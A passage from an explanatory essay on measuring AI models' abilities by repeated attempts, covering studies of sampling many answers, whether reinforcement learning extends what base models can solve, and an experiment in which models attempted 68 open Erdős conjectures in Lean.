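The DeepSeek result beat the 43 percent that the best system of the time achieved with one attempt. On these tasks a weaker model with many attempts could outperform a stronger one with a single attempt, and sometimes cost less.

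The gains were useful only where a computer could check the answers, for example by running a program on test cases. The mathematics problems had no such check. In 10,000 attempts at each problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, found the right answer at least once for 98.4 percent of them. But when Brown and colleagues tried three automatic ways of choosing one answer, including a vote, the best was right on only 41.4 percent of the problems, up from 40.5 percent with 100 attempts. After a hundred attempts, the most common answer is unlikely to change, and a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will lose the vote.

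The 57 percent for Pythia-160M is less impressive than it looks, because many answers to such problems are small whole numbers and a model with 10,000 guesses can be right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers and found sound reasoning in more than 90 percent of them, but those answers came from the much larger Llama model, on easier problems.

The last row of the table may not show a true zero. Ten thousand failures on a problem show only that *p* is probably below 0.03 percent, and Gemma-2B's average success rate on a single attempt was lower than that. The researchers suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little computer code in training. If so, more attempts would be a very inefficient substitute for more training.

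For a language model, *p* may never be exactly zero. These models choose each token at random according to probabilities, and if every token always has some chance, so does every possible text. Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. This is true but uninteresting, because random typing would eventually do the same. In practice, researchers often set the software to ignore the least likely tokens, which gives many texts a probability of exactly zero. Whether a model's *p* is tiny or zero can therefore depend on a setting that has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

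A model can also score zero on a problem because the test is faulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger version of the model, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 primary-school arithmetic problems and solved all but one at least once. The official answer to that one was wrong, but anyone who saw only the scores might have taken the failure as a limit of the model. Similarly, of the 122 programming contest problems that the researchers could check, 35 had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct.

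### Whether training adds what more attempts would not

Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the training makes whatever led to a right answer more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained this way can solve problems that the original, or base, model could not. They gave both models many attempts.

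With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 128 attempts solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version. The pattern was similar for computer code and for problems with pictures.

Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Training concentrates the model's attempts on approaches that already worked, which raises its chance on the first problem to 90 percent but lowers its chance on the second to 0.01 percent. With one attempt per problem, the trained model will solve 45 percent of the problems on average and the base model 5 percent. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained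 model will almost certainly solve the first but have a 2 percent chance of solving the second.

Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses. They read the base model's correct answers to the 25 arithmetic problems it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the problems. The successes are also far too frequent to come from random typing, since the base models needed at most a couple of thousand attempts.

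Their conclusion that the reasoning of current trained models was already present in the base models goes further than the evidence. Part of that evidence comes from measuring how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, using 16 answers to each of two problems. The trained models were also fairly small, and most had relatively short training. The researchers left open whether much longer training would let a trained model overtake its base model for good.

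Two replies appeared within months. In *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the original model had failed in every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on difficult competition problems at every number of attempts they tried.

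These replies make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do. But they don't show that the base model's *p* was zero on any problem, because the Nvidia researchers could also make only a limited number of attempts. The title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests that the question was still open in 2026.

The disagreement is partly about what "new capability" means. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem about 21 percent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, so one could say that the solution was always within its reach. But a solution within a thousand attempts was extremely unlikely before training and is now almost certain.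 If capability is measured under stated conditions, such as a limit on attempts, the model has gained a new one.

Teaching had a different effect from practice. Yue and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and it stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tried. The worked solutions seem to have supplied methods that the base model rarely or never found alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model would have found them in a billion attempts.

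### Five models and 68 open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models 68 conjectures that nobody had yet proved or disproved, whereas the problems above all had known answers. Most come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. To settle one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, so that a computer could check every step.

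Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Epoch AI, which ran the experiment, also let Astra try again, often with more money. These extra attempts do not count towards its score, but they show how much its results varied. The table includes its successes in the original run.

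| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős, who worked on it in 1931, conjectured that in such a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. If the researchers had stopped after one failed attempt, or kept strictly to $300, they would have recorded the problem as beyond the model.

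Problems 74 and 126 are the best ones for comparing the models because Astra solved them reliably. All ten of its successes on them cost less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed both. A model with a 50 percent chance on each problem would fail both a quarter of the time, so one model's two failures are weak evidence. But if all four models had a 50 percent chance, they would all fail both problems less than once in 200 experiments. So at least some of them are probably much weaker than Astra on these problems at this price. The experiment can't show whether their *p* is 20 percent, one in a million or zero, or whether a budget of $3,000 would help.

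Astra's own failures are just as ambiguous. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without settling any, but that is only about three attempts per conjecture. If it could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. The whole series of attempts cost over $220,000, so repeating attempts to find out whether it could solve these conjectures would soon become very expensive.

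A model may also fail because of the required format. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier proof by an OpenAI model, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Much of the extra length came from deriving an advanced result that the Lean library did not contain. A model might find a correct argument but use up its budget before it could write the argument out in Lean.

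Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve twelve of these 17 problems in the earlier attempts. Those twelve were therefore possible to solve, but this does not show that Astra, or any of the four models that scored zero, would have solved them with more attempts.

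Some of the other conjectures may be true zeros for everyone. One famous problem on the list is to find how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the usual axioms of mathematics may not determine which. If they don't, no proof from those axioms could settle the question, and every model would fail at any budget. A mathematician might be able to prove that the axioms leave the question open, which even a million failed attempts would not show.
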